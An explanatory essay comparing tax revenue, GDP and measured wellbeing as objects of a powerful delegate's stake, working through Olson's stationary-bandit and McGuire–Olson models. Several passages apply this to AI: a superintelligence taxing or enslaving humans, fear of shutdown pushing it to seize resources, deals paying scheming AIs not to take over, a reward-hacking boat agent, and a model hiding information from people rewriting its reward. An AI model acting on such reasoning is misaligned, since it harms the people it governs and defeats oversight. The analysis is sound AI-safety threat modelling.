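# What to tie a delegate's stake to: output, revenue or measured wellbeing

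## What a stake is and what it can be attached to

A stake is a reward or claim whose size depends on how a governed population does. People look for a stake to offer when they hand power to somebody they cannot easily punish or replace, such as a king, a minister with a safe majority, a company with a monopoly or, in more recent writing, an AI system. Economists call a party that acts for others an agent, but "delegate" fits better when that party ends up stronger than the people it acts for. Courts, elections and the threat of dismissal keep weaker agents in line. A delegate that can ignore them needs some other reason to govern well, and one old proposal is to make its gains and losses follow the population's.

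The "gains" have to be measured, so the reward must follow some quantity, called the object of the stake. The quantities that governments collect (tax receipts, national output, survey answers about how people's lives are going) are all proxies for how well people's lives are going. Philosophers and psychologists call this flourishing, but they disagree about what it consists of. Much of the discussion builds on an argument about warlords, which uses tax, the crudest of these quantities.

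### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson wanted to know how much truth there was in an Italian villager's argument for monarchy, which was that a king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) found his answer in 1920s China, where warlords held much of the country, taxed heavily and kept much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for hunting down bandits and for defeating the sizeable army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. This looks odd at first, because a warlord steals from them every year instead of stealing once and leaving as a raider does.

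Olson explains the preference by how each kind of theft affects production. Where raiders, whom he calls roving bandits, pass through and take whatever they find, people have little reason to grow or build anything the next band could carry off, so there is little to eat or steal. A stationary bandit settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular part of everyone's income as tax. His subjects keep the rest, so they have a reason to work, save and invest, which raises the income he can tax next year. He forbids murder and maiming because dead or injured subjects pay him less tax. He also pays for other public goods (things such as order or flood defences, which benefit everybody at once) whenever they raise taxable income enough to repay him. He ends up with far more than he could have plundered, and his subjects are far better off than under roving bandits, even if he doesn't care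 about them.

Olson calls the ruler's motive an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in a society large enough that harming the society's production harms the holder. An interest can be more or less encompassing. A ruler who collects a third of any rise in national income will spend on public goods until his last dollar raises that income by three dollars, because his third then just covers the cost. His subjects would gain from more spending, since a dollar that raises income by two is still worth spending, but he would lose by it. A narrower interest restrains its holder much less. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost the society at least a hundred times what its clients win.

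The bandit's self-interest leads him to extract as well as build. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. He expects the bandit to set taxes at the rate that raises the most revenue and to keep whatever he does not need to spend on public goods. The bandit spends more of this money on armies and conquests than on palaces. A ruling majority would tax less, because its members also earn wages and profits, which high taxes shrink.

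The ruler's good behaviour also depends on how long he expects to rule. A ruler who expects to be gone within a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and if his horizon is short enough, he turns back into a roving bandit. So the security of a delegate's position creates the need for a stake and also makes the stake work. Olson doubted that rulers are often secure enough to behave well, and could find no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts.

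The bandit also shares his subjects' income without sharing their dangers, a further limit that follows from Olson's account though he does not discuss it. A poisoned well or a collapsing mine affects the bandit only through lost tax, and the well does not affect him at all if the people who drink from it pay no tax. A village headman who drinks from the same well has a different reason to keep it clean, since he could be poisoned himself, and no share of the village's income would give the bandit that reason.

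Thompson (2026) applies Olson's logic to AI in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that is far stronger than humanity, gives no weight to human welfare, and wants people's zinc to make paperclips. People who lose everything stop mining, so a patient enough AI does better by taxing their zinc every year than by seizing it all at once. Thompson argues that human labour would stay worth taxing because the AI's own processing power has better uses than mundane work. He separately considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and argues that it has little reason to steal but may do great damage as a side effect.

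### The quantities on offer

Thompson's AI has a stake because it can take what people make, not because anyone granted it one. Where people still have a say in the terms, they can tie the stake to another quantity, and there are four main kinds.

Tax revenue can be gross, meaning everything the treasury collects, or net, meaning what remains after public spending. If a road costs the treasury ten million and raises tax receipts by six million, a delegate with a share of gross revenue gains by building it, while a delegate with a share of net revenue loses. Olson's bandit has a stake in net revenue, since he pays for the road himself.

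Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services that a territory produces in a period. Counting only final goods prevents double counting, so a loaf sold to a household counts but the flour inside it does not count again. Statisticians also estimate, or impute, a value for some things that nobody sells, such as the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, but they leave out most unpaid care. GDP includes the income that people keep as well as the part that the treasury takes, so it covers more of their material life than revenue does, though neither total shows who receives the money.

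Subjective wellbeing is how people say they feel, or how satisfied they say they are with their lives. Survey respondents usually give a number from 0 to 10, and a country's figure is the average answer in a sample of its residents. Some economists also work with totals, measured in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, so if a thousand people move from 6 to 7 and stay there for a year, the gain is a thousand WELLBYs. Averages and totals can move in opposite directions when the number of people changes.

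A composite index combines several measures into one score or reports them side by side. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes one that covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, using survey answers as well as behavioural and administrative records. Combining these into one score requires deciding how much each counts, for example how much weight to give health relative to friendship. Ruan and colleagues concede that they have no empirically calibrated weights, and they want safeguards that stop a gain in one area from hiding serious harm in another.

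Any of these figures may cover only some of the people the delegate governs. The people whose income or answers count toward a figure are its measured population. A survey that reaches only households, for example, misses prisoners and the homeless.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once people use it as a target. For instance, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend their lessons on test practice, so that scores rise while pupils learn less of what the test leaves out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes this example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The remedy in the example is to pay teachers a fixed salary instead.

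### An objective or a payment

A human delegate already has their own goals, so a stake can only influence them as pay. Developers help shape what an AI system pursues, so they could also make the stake one of the system's goals.

Designers can make the quantity the objective. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the designer writes a reward function that scores what the system does, and training shifts the system towards whatever scores well. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for their users' wellbeing, suggests asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers would use the answers first to evaluate the model and then, after validating them, to train it. Ruan and colleagues are more cautious about their own index and say it is not ready to be used alone as a reward function.

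Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mostly reject the idea that a system with the right objective needs no incentive. The system's goal comes from the reward as stated, and whatever the statement leaves out puts the system and its designers at odds again. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system found that it could score highly by circling around the targets and never finishing the race.

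The other route is payment, which suits an AI that wants resources for ends its developers never intended. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI that gives itself a 50 percent chance of seizing everything and values resources in proportion to their amount. To keep it from trying, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe. Now suppose its developers have trained it to value extra resources less and less, so that w dollars are worth 1 − e^(−0.01w) to it. Everything it could seize is then worth at most 1 to it, and a 50 percent chance of getting it is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks people are 51 percent likely to keep their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough, or roughly 10 cents a day.

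Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* sketches how people might make such a payment by donating to a foundation that serves the AI's interests, with most of the money held in escrow until somebody can check whether the AI kept its side of the deal. Lukas Finnveden's *notes on cooperating with unaligned ais* considers a company that pledges 10 percent of its equity. The system only has to respond to the offer, as Alexa Pan of Redwood points out in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, so neither arrangement requires it to have experiences.

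These payments buy cooperation, and most of them are wages more than stakes. Forethought's 10 cents a day stays the same whether or not people thrive, and the value of Finnveden's equity depends on one company. Redwood's version is closer to a stake, since the AI would hold something like "equity in a future where humans are in control", but humans can stay in control while many of them live badly. For the wage to become a stake in a population, its size would have to depend on revenue, output or wellbeing. Forethought's formula suggests that $394 already gives the AI about 98 percent of the value that any sum could bring it, so a bonus on top would add little incentive. The payment would have to rise and fall with the chosen measure within those first few hundred dollars.

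The choice of quantity matters on both routes because the delegate does better when the number rises, whether or not anyone's life has improved. The two routes go wrong in different ways. A system that has the number as its objective has nothing to weigh against it, so any way of raising the number is worth taking, however small the gain. It may also withhold information from people who are about to rewrite its reward, since the new reward looks like a loss when judged by the old one. And training may instil a different goal from the one the designers wrote down, in which case their choice of quantity has little effect.

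A paid AI system will exploit the gap between the measured number and how people's lives actually go only as far as the extra pay justifies the effort. But it still has its own goals, may not believe it will be paid, and will keep comparing the pay with what it could seize. Forethought accepts that an AI nearly certain of winning would rebel even if it were offered payment.

The two routes also suit different quantities. Olson's ruler collects his own reward, so he does not have to trust anyone to pay it. Average life satisfaction produces no money, so someone else has to fund a payment based on it and keep the fund out of the delegate's reach, which is hard when the delegate is the strongest party around. Life satisfaction avoids this problem as a training objective, because a score does not need a fund. I expect much of the disagreement about revenue and wellbeing comes from people having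 different routes in mind.

### Five positions

The proposals for what to do about all this fall into five groups.

- Those who favour revenue would give the delegate a share of the taxes it collects, since it then loses whenever it damages the production that it taxes.
- Those who favour output would give it a share of GDP, which also counts the income that people keep.
- Those who favour measured wellbeing would pay or train it on what people report about their own lives, much as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) imagines companies that sell AI assistants earning more when their users flourish.
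- Those who favour several measures, Ruan and colleagues among them, would combine indicators so that the delegate cannot do well on one while ruining another.
- Those who favour no welfare index would keep any such number out of the delegate's reward, a position that draws support from the warning in *Positive Alignment* (2026) against treating wellbeing as a single thing to maximise when people should be the authors of their own lives.

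## The case for a share of tax revenue

A delegate with a share of the taxes can collect its own pay. Unless it controls the currency, it cannot easily fake the total, because somebody has to hand the money over. Rulers have paid officials this way for centuries, with very uneven results, and economists have worked out in some detail what such pay should lead a delegate to do. The standard model is by Olson and another economist, Martin McGuire.

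### The McGuire–Olson model

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, ask how much a ruler with a monopoly on theft will take and how much he will spend on public goods. Let G stand for that spending. If taxes did no harm, the country would produce Y(G), its potential output, which rises with G but by less and less. Taxes do discourage production, so at a tax rate of t only a fraction r(t) of potential output survives. Actual output is then r(t)·Y(G), and the treasury collects t·r(t)·Y(G). The ruler pays for the public goods out of this and keeps

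t·r(t)·Y(G) − G.

He picks the tax rate and the level of spending that make this sum as large as possible, which gives two conditions.

The first condition fixes the tax rate. A higher rate gives him a larger share of a smaller output, and he stops raising it when the two effects cancel, which is where revenue peaks. This happens at r(t) + t·r′(t) = 0, where r′(t) is the change in the surviving fraction as the rate rises, which is negative. G does not appear in the condition, so he chooses the same tax rate however much he spends on public goods.

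The second condition determines how much he spends. He adds to G until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, so that t·r(t)·Y′(G) = 1, where Y′(G) is the potential output that one more unit of public goods adds. Dividing both sides by t gives r(t)·Y′(G) = 1/t. The left side is the rise in actual output from the last unit he spends, which must equal one divided by his tax rate. Olson's ruler follows this rule when he collects a third of any gain and stops spending at the point where another dollar adds three dollars of output.

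The model treats the supply of labour as fixed and captures all the harm from taxes in r(t). McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, lets people choose how much to work and finds that a greedy ruler may spend more on public goods than a gentle one. Heavy taxes shrink the greedy ruler's tax base so much that he invests to recover some of it.

### Four objects compared

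A worked example shows how much depends on exactly what the stake is tied to. Suppose r(t) = 1 − t, so a 30 percent tax destroys 30 percent of potential output, and Y(G) = 40√G, so quadrupling spending on public goods doubles potential output. *Public production goods and excess tax burden*, a set of lecture notes built on the same model, uses the first assumption as the special case of maximum loss from taxation.

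The first delegate keeps net revenue. The treasury collects t(1−t) of potential output, a share that peaks at a quarter when the tax rate is 50 percent. One more unit of public goods adds 20/√G to potential output, so the delegate spends until 0.25 × 20/√G = 1, which gives G = 25. Potential output is then 200 and actual output is 100. The delegate collects 50, spends 25 and keeps 25, and the residents keep the other 50.

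In the other three cases, suppose the delegate's pay is too small to matter, so all the revenue goes into public goods. A delegate paid on gross revenue picks the same 50 percent tax rate, but spending no longer reduces its pay. It spends everything it collects, so G = 0.25 × 40√G, which gives G = 100.

A delegate paid on output has a reason to hold taxes down, since taxes reduce that output. When all revenue goes into public goods, √G = 40t(1−t) and output is 1600·t(1−t)², which is largest when the tax rate t is one third. Residents' after-tax income is 1600·t(1−t)³, so if the goal is to maximise that instead, the best rate falls to one quarter.

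| Object of the stake | Tax rate | Public goods | Output | Residents keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | 50% | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Gross revenue | 50% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Output | 33.3% | 79 | 237 | 158 |
| Residents' retained income | 25% | 56.25 | 225 | 168.75 |

Residents do worst when the delegate's stake is tied to net revenue, as it is by default for Olson's bandit. They keep less than a third of what they would keep if the stake were tied to their own income. Part of the reason is that at a 50 percent tax rate, a unit of spending must add more than 2 to output before the delegate gains from it. A bridge that costs 10 and adds 18 to output would leave the country 8 better off, but the delegate would collect only 9 in revenue from it and so does not build it.

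The rest of the gap comes from the tax rate. The last unit that a delegate spends in the bottom row of the table also adds 2 to output, but for a different reason. At a 25 percent tax rate, raising one more unit of revenue shrinks output by 2, so residents lose 3, including the tax itself. Spending that unit adds 2 to output, of which residents get 1.5 and the treasury gets 0.5. The treasury's share allows a tax cut worth another 1.5 to residents, so their total gain equals the 3 they lost.

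Whoever sets the terms of the stake can improve on the first row in at least two ways. One is to give the delegate 1 percent of net revenue and pay the rest to residents as a dividend. The delegate would make the same choices as before, because whatever maximizes net revenue also maximizes 1 percent of it, and residents would end up with almost 75. The second is to cap the tax rate. The best cap in this example, 25 percent, raises what residents keep from 50 to about 84. It also cuts public goods from 25 to 14, because a delegate that collects only a quarter of any gain in output will fund another unit of public goods only if it adds at least 4 to output.

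The ranking also holds under a milder assumption about taxes. If the surviving fraction is 1 − t², so that low taxes do very little damage, a delegate with a stake in net revenue taxes at about 58 percent and leaves residents 87, while one that aims at residents' retained income leaves them 281.

Gross revenue looks better than net revenue in the table only because the delegate can spend the money on something that raises output. At G = 100, the last unit spent adds just 1 to output and 0.5 to revenue, and a delegate who could borrow would keep spending past that point.

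### Rulers who also earn a living

In Olson's model, a ruling majority taxes less than a bandit because it also earns wages and profits. To calculate how much less, suppose the majority earns a fraction F of the country's market income. It keeps F·(1−t)·r(t)·Y(G) from its own earnings and also receives the tax surplus, t·r(t)·Y(G) − G. It chooses the tax rate t and spending G that maximize the total.

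McGuire and Olson prove that once the majority earns a large enough share of market income, it taxes only to pay for public goods and provides the ideal amount of them. They call such a majority "super-encompassing".

In the example above, a group that earns a quarter of market income taxes at 33 percent, spends 44 on public goods and has about 15 left over for itself. A group that earns a third has nothing left over. At a 25 percent tax rate, raising one more unit of revenue costs residents 3 units, and this group bears 1 of them, which cancels the unit it would gain. It therefore stops at 25 percent, and every figure matches the bottom row of the table. People outside the group pay the same tax rate and use the same roads as people inside it, even if nobody in the group cares about them.

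This suggests that a stake combining a share of net revenue with a share of what residents keep would be better than revenue alone. A delegate's choices depend on the ratio of the two shares, so it could hold 0.3 percent of net revenue and 0.1 percent of what residents keep and behave like a group that earns a third of the country's income. But this only works if the delegate accepts the small share of revenue. A ruler strong enough to take the whole surplus would need a claim on a third of everybody's income to have the same incentive.

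*The Power to Tax* (Brennan and Buchanan 1980) shows that even a majority trying to exploit the minority will keep the tax rate below the level that maximizes revenue, if its members pay the same tax as everyone else. This is because the harm to taxpayers from each extra dollar of revenue grows without limit as the rate approaches that level, and the majority bears about half of that harm.

Residents under a delegate whose stake is tied to net revenue might hope to make up for its low spending by taxing themselves and buying more public goods locally. Azfar and McGuire show in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* that they would choose not to. In the example, a local tax that raises one unit on top of the delegate's 50 percent shrinks output by 2. Residents lose the unit they pay and half of the lost output, a total of 2. The public goods bought with that unit add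 2 to output, but the delegate takes half, so residents get back only 1. They would prefer a lower total tax rate, but a local government cannot lower the delegate's. Even a perfectly democratic council would therefore levy no tax of its own, and Azfar and McGuire conclude that handing power to local councils would not protect a minority from a central government that lives off it.

Dourado compared 162 countries in *An Olsonian puzzle* and found that the more democratic ones have larger governments, which is a problem for the prediction that majorities tax less than autocrats. For a country of average wealth, he estimates that government spending would be about 24.5 percent of GDP under a complete autocracy and 37.5 percent under a complete democracy. The pattern held when he used tax burdens instead. I don't think this refutes the model, because autocrats can take money through state companies,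 bribes and seizures that aren't recorded as taxes, and democracies spend much of their revenue on things voters want. Olson also warned that democracies full of narrow lobbies may redistribute more than dictatorships do. But Dourado's finding does mean that a low tax rate is poor evidence that a ruler's interests are close to his subjects'.

### Choosing what to tax

In the McGuire–Olson model, a tax on all income rewards the ruler for any public good that raises income. Brennan and Buchanan start from a harder case, in which a king's tax receipts do not depend on what he provides. He provides no public goods, because anything he spends on them reduces what he keeps. Even if voters cannot control his spending, they may be able to use a constitution to decide in advance what he is allowed to tax.

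Brennan and Buchanan would limit the tax to something that people buy more of when the public good is better. Their main example is a king who may tax only cars, fuel, tyres and other things that people need for driving. Hardly anyone buys a car where there are no roads, so he has to build some before he can collect much. He does this without a court or auditor making him, and he keeps building as long as an extra unit of spending brings in more than a unit of tax.

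In the ideal case, the king breaks even only if he spends nearly all the revenue, and the amount he spends is exactly what the public wants. Brennan and Buchanan concede that such fine tuning may be impossible. The tax base can be too narrow, as it would be if a government tried to fund highways by taxing car air conditioners. The link between the base and the public good can also be too weak. If each unit spent on roads brings in only half a unit of tax, the king does better by building none. Letting him tax several things that people use with the same public good eases both problems, because each new road then raises revenue from several taxes.

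Governments sometimes fund an agency from a tax that brings in less when the agency does its job well. From 1974 the United States spent part of its fuel tax on urban buses and trains. Drivers who switch to the train stop paying the tax, so a transit agency that depends on it loses money by running a good service.

A delegate who receives a share of a tax's revenue looks after the taxed activity and whatever supports it, and may work against the alternatives. For example, a delegate paid from fuel tax has a reason to hold back railways. An income tax covers far more activity, but a share of it still doesn't reward the delegate for a free park or quiet streets at night unless these raise earnings.

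Tying the stake to land value would capture some of those things. The American economist Henry George argued in the nineteenth century that governments should live on a tax on land, which nobody can hide or move abroad and which doesn't shrink when taxed. If a district gets cleaner air or safer streets, people want to move there, and they bid up rents until living there is no better a deal than living elsewhere. The improvement raises the price of land even if nobody's income changes, so a delegate with a share of land values is paid for it.

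The Henry George theorem, which the economists Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz set out in the 1970s, makes this exact for one ideal case. N identical people live in a town with a fixed amount of land, produce f(N) between them and share a public good that costs G, so each can consume (f(N) − G)/N. A bigger town spreads G over more people but crowds the land. Consumption per person peaks at the size where one more resident would add exactly as much output as they consume. If workers each earn what the last of them adds, landowners collect the rest of the output, and at the best size this rent equals G. For example, if f(N) = 20√N and G = 100, the best size is 100 people. They produce 200 and consume 100, and the remaining 100 is land rent, which exactly pays for the public good.

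The theorem holds only if residents can move freely and have somewhere else to go. Rents in a badly run town fall because people leave it. If the same delegate runs every town, people can still move between districts, so rents still show which districts are better. But nobody can lower the general level of rents by leaving the territory. Rents also depend on what people can pay, so an improvement that only poor residents value hardly changes them. And the delegate may be able to raise prices in one place by forbidding building in another.

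### Shares in a country and in a person

Curtis Yarvin, a software developer who wrote his political essays under the name Mencius Moldbug, would make the whole state a company. Shareholders would own the country and choose a board, which would hire and fire a chief executive with full power to govern. Residents would be customers without a vote. Yarvin argues that a business looks after its customers because it wants their money, and that a government with the same motive would have no reason to waste their money or let crime spread. He imagines thousands of small states like this, whose residents can move between them.

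The company's profit is net revenue, so without competition it would make the choices in the first row of the table. Yarvin's company differs from Olson's bandit in having a share price, which gives even an owner with no patience a reason to care about the distant future. If the company earns a profit of 25 a year and investors want a 5 percent return, it is worth 500. If the chief executive seizes an extra 100 this year and frightens people into producing less, so that profits fall to 15 a year, the company is worth 300. The owners, including those who planned to sell next week, gain 100 in revenue but lose 200 in the value of their shares.

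This works only if the shareholders can dismiss an executive who commands the army. Yarvin proposes putting cryptographic locks on the weapons, so that they stop working for anyone who defies the owners. But the locks would have to hold against the delegate, and people give a delegate a stake because they doubt that their controls will hold.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed something similar for individual taxpayers. A government would sell the right to part of a person's future taxes, and the buyer could keep that claim or resell it. The sale would not change what the person owes, but the holder of the claim would gain when the taxpayer earned more, as an actor's agent does. If the taxpayer pays $10,000 a year in tax and a training course would raise this by $2,000 a year for the rest of his career, the holder has good reason to find the course and pay for it. A government with millions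 of taxpayers rarely does this for any one of them.

A delegate can raise any national total while neglecting particular people. Hanson's claims avoid this weakness because each is tied to one person's taxes. But the holder of a claim on your taxes wants you to earn more, which may not be what you want. If a banker becomes a schoolteacher because he would be happier, the holder of his claim receives less money. If the banker stays at home for some years to bring up a child, the holder receives nothing for those years.

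### Short horizons and insecure tenure

A share of future revenue does not restrain a ruler who expects to lose power soon. Olson thinks this explains why subjects once wished their king a long life, and why they accepted a king's son as his successor even though the son was rarely the best person for the job. A king who wants his son to inherit cares about revenue after his own death.

A ruler cannot solve this problem by promising never to seize people's property. He would gain if they believed him, because they would invest more. But no judge can hold an absolute ruler to his word, so people discount his promise and invest less than the model assumes. Nor can anyone in such a state guarantee an orderly succession, because anyone with the power to install the next ruler could also remove the current one. Olson admits that elected leaders often have even shorter horizons than autocrats,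 but people in a secure democracy still plan for their great-grandchildren because they trust courts that will outlast the government.

An AI system might have less trouble with time. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper about the AI that wants zinc, works out how patient such a system would have to be. It can seize everything once and get S, then only a smaller amount, s, in each later year. Or it can tax them and get T every year, where T lies between s and S. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value that the AI now puts on a unit it will receive next year. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1−δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1−δ). The AI prefers to tax if

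δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by not stealing, and the left side is next year's loss from having stolen, as the AI values it today. If the AI could either seize 100 now and 10 a year afterwards or tax 40 every year, it would tax as long as δ is at least two thirds.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But δ also depends on how likely the system thinks it is to be removed. If it sees a 40 percent chance each year that people will shut it down or a rival will replace it, then δ can be no higher than 0.6, and in the example it steals. The fear of removal, which keeps an ordinary official honest, would therefore make this delegate dangerous. Fast growth also lowers δ. A system that could in a year double whatever it seized would value next year's unit at half of this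 year's, however long it expected to last. This case worries me more, because a new and fast-growing AI may have excellent uses for resources right away.

Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit itself, for instance by fixing a tax schedule or capping its share, so that people produce more. Olson's objection to the promises of kings applies fully here, so the AI would need to bind itself in a way that people could check and that it could not later undo.

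Two extensions of the model relax the assumption that one AI controls everyone permanently. In the first, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move some of their production to a neighbour. An AI that takes too much loses them for good. The patience condition stays the same, except that s is now what the AI can take from those who remain. In this version, people never gain by fighting back, but they do gain by leaving if the neighbour takes less. If the AIs agree to take the same amount, people gain nothing by moving.

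In the second extension the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future revenue to protect. Thompson adapts a solution from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI accepts if β is at least I/E, where β is the value it puts today on a unit it will receive later, E is what the zinc would be worth to it on delivery, and I is what it gets by ignoring people altogether. By Thompson's own payoffs, people who sell on credit get the full gains from trade, more than they get when an AI taxes them, although he presents this as the bleakest case for humanity. But every producer has to hold back, and Olson's earlier work on collective action gives good reasons to doubt that millions of people would manage this without an organiser.

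The AI might also force people to work. Thompson accepts this and argues that the same logic would still protect them from needless cruelty. A patient owner would give its slaves food, health care and schooling wherever these raised what it could extract over the years. Its stake in their output would be total, and it would have no reason to let them keep more than they needed to stay productive.

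## The case for a share of national output

A share of tax revenue pays the delegate for what it can take from people. If its pay follows national output instead, a dollar a baker keeps counts as much as a dollar the treasury collects from her, so the delegate gains nothing by moving money from one to the other. It also gains from the whole benefit of a public project, so it would build the bridge that Olson's bandit did not find worth building. Its taxes are lower too, so residents in the worked example keep about three times as much as they do under the bandit.

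But the pay has to replace the right to keep taxes. If the bandit in that example receives 1 percent of output and can still keep the surplus, he lowers his tax rate only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent.

Governments also already measure output. Most publish GDP every quarter and follow a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts. The UN Economic and Social Council, in *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), called the resulting measures "credible, comparable and authoritative". Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up what firms produce, what people and firms earn, or what buyers spend, and the three totals should agree. A delegate that invents a factory's output therefore has to invent its wages, profits and customers too. This makes fraud harder but does not prevent it, and Chinese officials with growth targets have reported growth that never happened.

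Because countries measure output by the same rules, people could also pay a delegate when its country's output grows faster than that of similar countries, so that it earns nothing from a worldwide boom. But the delegate would then also gain when those other countries did badly.

### How closely GDP follows living standards

The economist Simon Kuznets drew up national income figures for the US Congress in 1934 and warned in his preface that one could scarcely infer the nation's welfare from them. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP, 2026) repeats his warning but has no doubt that household income is a major part of household welfare.

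Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, estimated the size of the gap. They imagine somebody who must live a whole life in one country without knowing whether he will be rich or poor, how hard he will work or when he will die. They then ask how far they could cut his consumption in the United States before he would just as soon live in, say, France. If he would accept 90 percent of American consumption, French welfare is 90 percent of the American level. They call this fraction λ, and in the simplest version of their model

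log λ = u·(e − e_US)/e_US + log(c/c_US) + v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US) − ½(σ² − σ²_US).

Here e is life expectancy, u is the value of a year of life in the country, c is average consumption, and v(ℓ) is the value of time away from paid work. In the last term, which accounts for inequality, σ² measures how widely consumption varies between people. Inequality lowers λ because the model uses the logarithm of consumption, so an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already consumes a lot. To value years of life, Jones and Klenow assume that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million.

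For their main results, they drop several simplifications and use household surveys from 13 countries. GDP per head and welfare have a correlation of 0.98, but in the median country they differ by about 35 percent. Welfare departs from GDP in opposite directions in France and China. The middle rows of the table are in log points, each roughly 1 percent.

| | France, 2005 | China, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
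| GDP per head (US = 100) | 67.2 | 10.1 |
| Life expectancy | +15.5 | −17.4 |
| Share of income consumed | −15.2 | −31.1 |
| Leisure | +8.3 | −1.6 |
| Inequality of consumption | +10.2 | +4.8 |
| Inequality of working hours | +12.4 | −1.4 |
| Welfare (US = 100) | 91.8 | 6.3 |

The French lived almost three years longer than Americans and worked 535 hours a year per person, to the Americans' 877. China's largest loss comes from low consumption, which was about two thirds of income, compared with nine tenths in the United States. Some of the rest went into investment, which raises GDP immediately but may not raise consumption later.

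The correlation is so high because incomes differ so much between countries. The richest country has more than 64 times the income of the poorest, so a gap of 35 percent barely affects the correlation. But a delegate governs one country, and decides things like the length of the working week or how much to spend on clean air. Decisions of this size can easily move GDP and welfare in opposite directions. On Jones and Klenow's settings, a year of life expectancy in the United States is worth about 6 percent of consumption. A policy that raised consumption by 5 percent and shortened lives by a year would therefore leave Americans slightly worse off, even though GDP per head went up.

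The evidence is more favourable to GDP over longer periods. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, income in the countries studied grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year. Welfare grew faster, by 3.1 percent a year, mostly because people were living longer.

Tying a stake to their measure would also have problems. It leaves out illness, public safety, political freedom and the natural environment. It also gives a year of life less value in poorer countries. Malawi's life expectancy of 50 lowers its score by 39 log points, while richer South Africa loses 55 points with a life expectancy of 61.

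### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts only what falls inside a line that statisticians call the production boundary. The boundary includes goods and services for sale, food that farmers grow for themselves, and public services, which statisticians mostly value at what they cost to provide. A delegate paid on GDP can neglect activities outside the boundary, and it gains by moving them inside even when nothing else about them changes.

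Unpaid care is the clearest case. Suppose a father who looks after his children at home takes a job that adds 30,000 to output and pays 20,000 to a nursery, which hires someone who had no paid work. GDP rises by 50,000, although 20,000 of this is care that the children already had. The delegate would subsidise nurseries and care homes, and might tax families with one earner more heavily. Many parents would welcome cheap childcare, but the delegate would press those who wanted to stay at home just as hard to take jobs.

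GDP doesn't count the value of free time. An hour of overtime raises GDP even if the worker would rather have had the hour off than the pay. The delegate would therefore favour longer working weeks, fewer holidays and later retirement, and would see France's short working year as a waste.

GDP counts health care but not the extra years that patients live. The delegate has good reason to keep workers healthy, because sick workers produce less, but much less reason to prevent illness among the retired. If a cheap pill spares a retired woman an operation, GDP falls by the price of the operation and rises only by the price of the pill and the value of any work the surgeon does instead.

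Much the same goes for safety. GDP counts spending on locks, alarms and guards, but not the safety of a street that needs none of them. The delegate would fight crime that interrupts production, such as extortion from shops, but could ignore domestic violence that rarely keeps the victim from work.

A free online encyclopaedia adds little to GDP, however many people use it, and a free map counts mainly through the advertising that pays for it. The International Monetary Fund argues in *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth* (2025) that official statistics have fallen so far behind new technology and business models that assessments of the world's economies may be off by trillions of dollars. A delegate paid according to current GDP figures would prefer subscriptions to free services. It would lose almost nothing if a lawsuit closed a free library that millions of people used every day.

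GDP is a gross measure, so it does not subtract the wear on machines or the loss of natural resources. If a company fells a forest and sells the timber for 100, GDP rises by up to 100, even if the standing trees were worth 60. A delegate paid on this year's GDP would fell the forest at once. One paid on GDP over several decades would keep enough trees for later harvests, but would still have no reason to spare a wood that people use only for walking.

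GDP also doesn't measure who receives the money. The delegate would accept a policy that added 101 to the income of one rich family and took 100 from a poor village. The delegate would build roads and schools wherever they added most to output, which is often where people are already productive. Jones and Klenow estimate that unequal consumption lowered welfare in South Africa by 28 percent relative to the United States. A stake in output removes the delegate's reason to take people's income but gives it no reason to leave that income with the people who earned it. Thompson's slave owner would do as well from a share of GDP as from a share of revenue.

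### What the 2025 revision changed

The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the SNA on 5 March 2025, and the IMF's *Press Release No. 25/072* (2025) encourages countries to implement it by 2029 or 2030. The new edition retains GDP and, according to the United Nations, the basic framework of the 2008 edition.

The most useful change for anyone designing a stake is that statisticians now treat the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, like wear on machines. Under the 2008 rules, as Singh (2025) explains, they recorded it as a change in the country's assets, separate from production. Subtracting depletion and wear from GDP gives net domestic product (NDP). The forest that added 100 to GDP adds only 40 to NDP, so a delegate paid on NDP has much less reason to sell it off. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023)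 recommended growth in NDP as the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, for use alongside growth in GDP.

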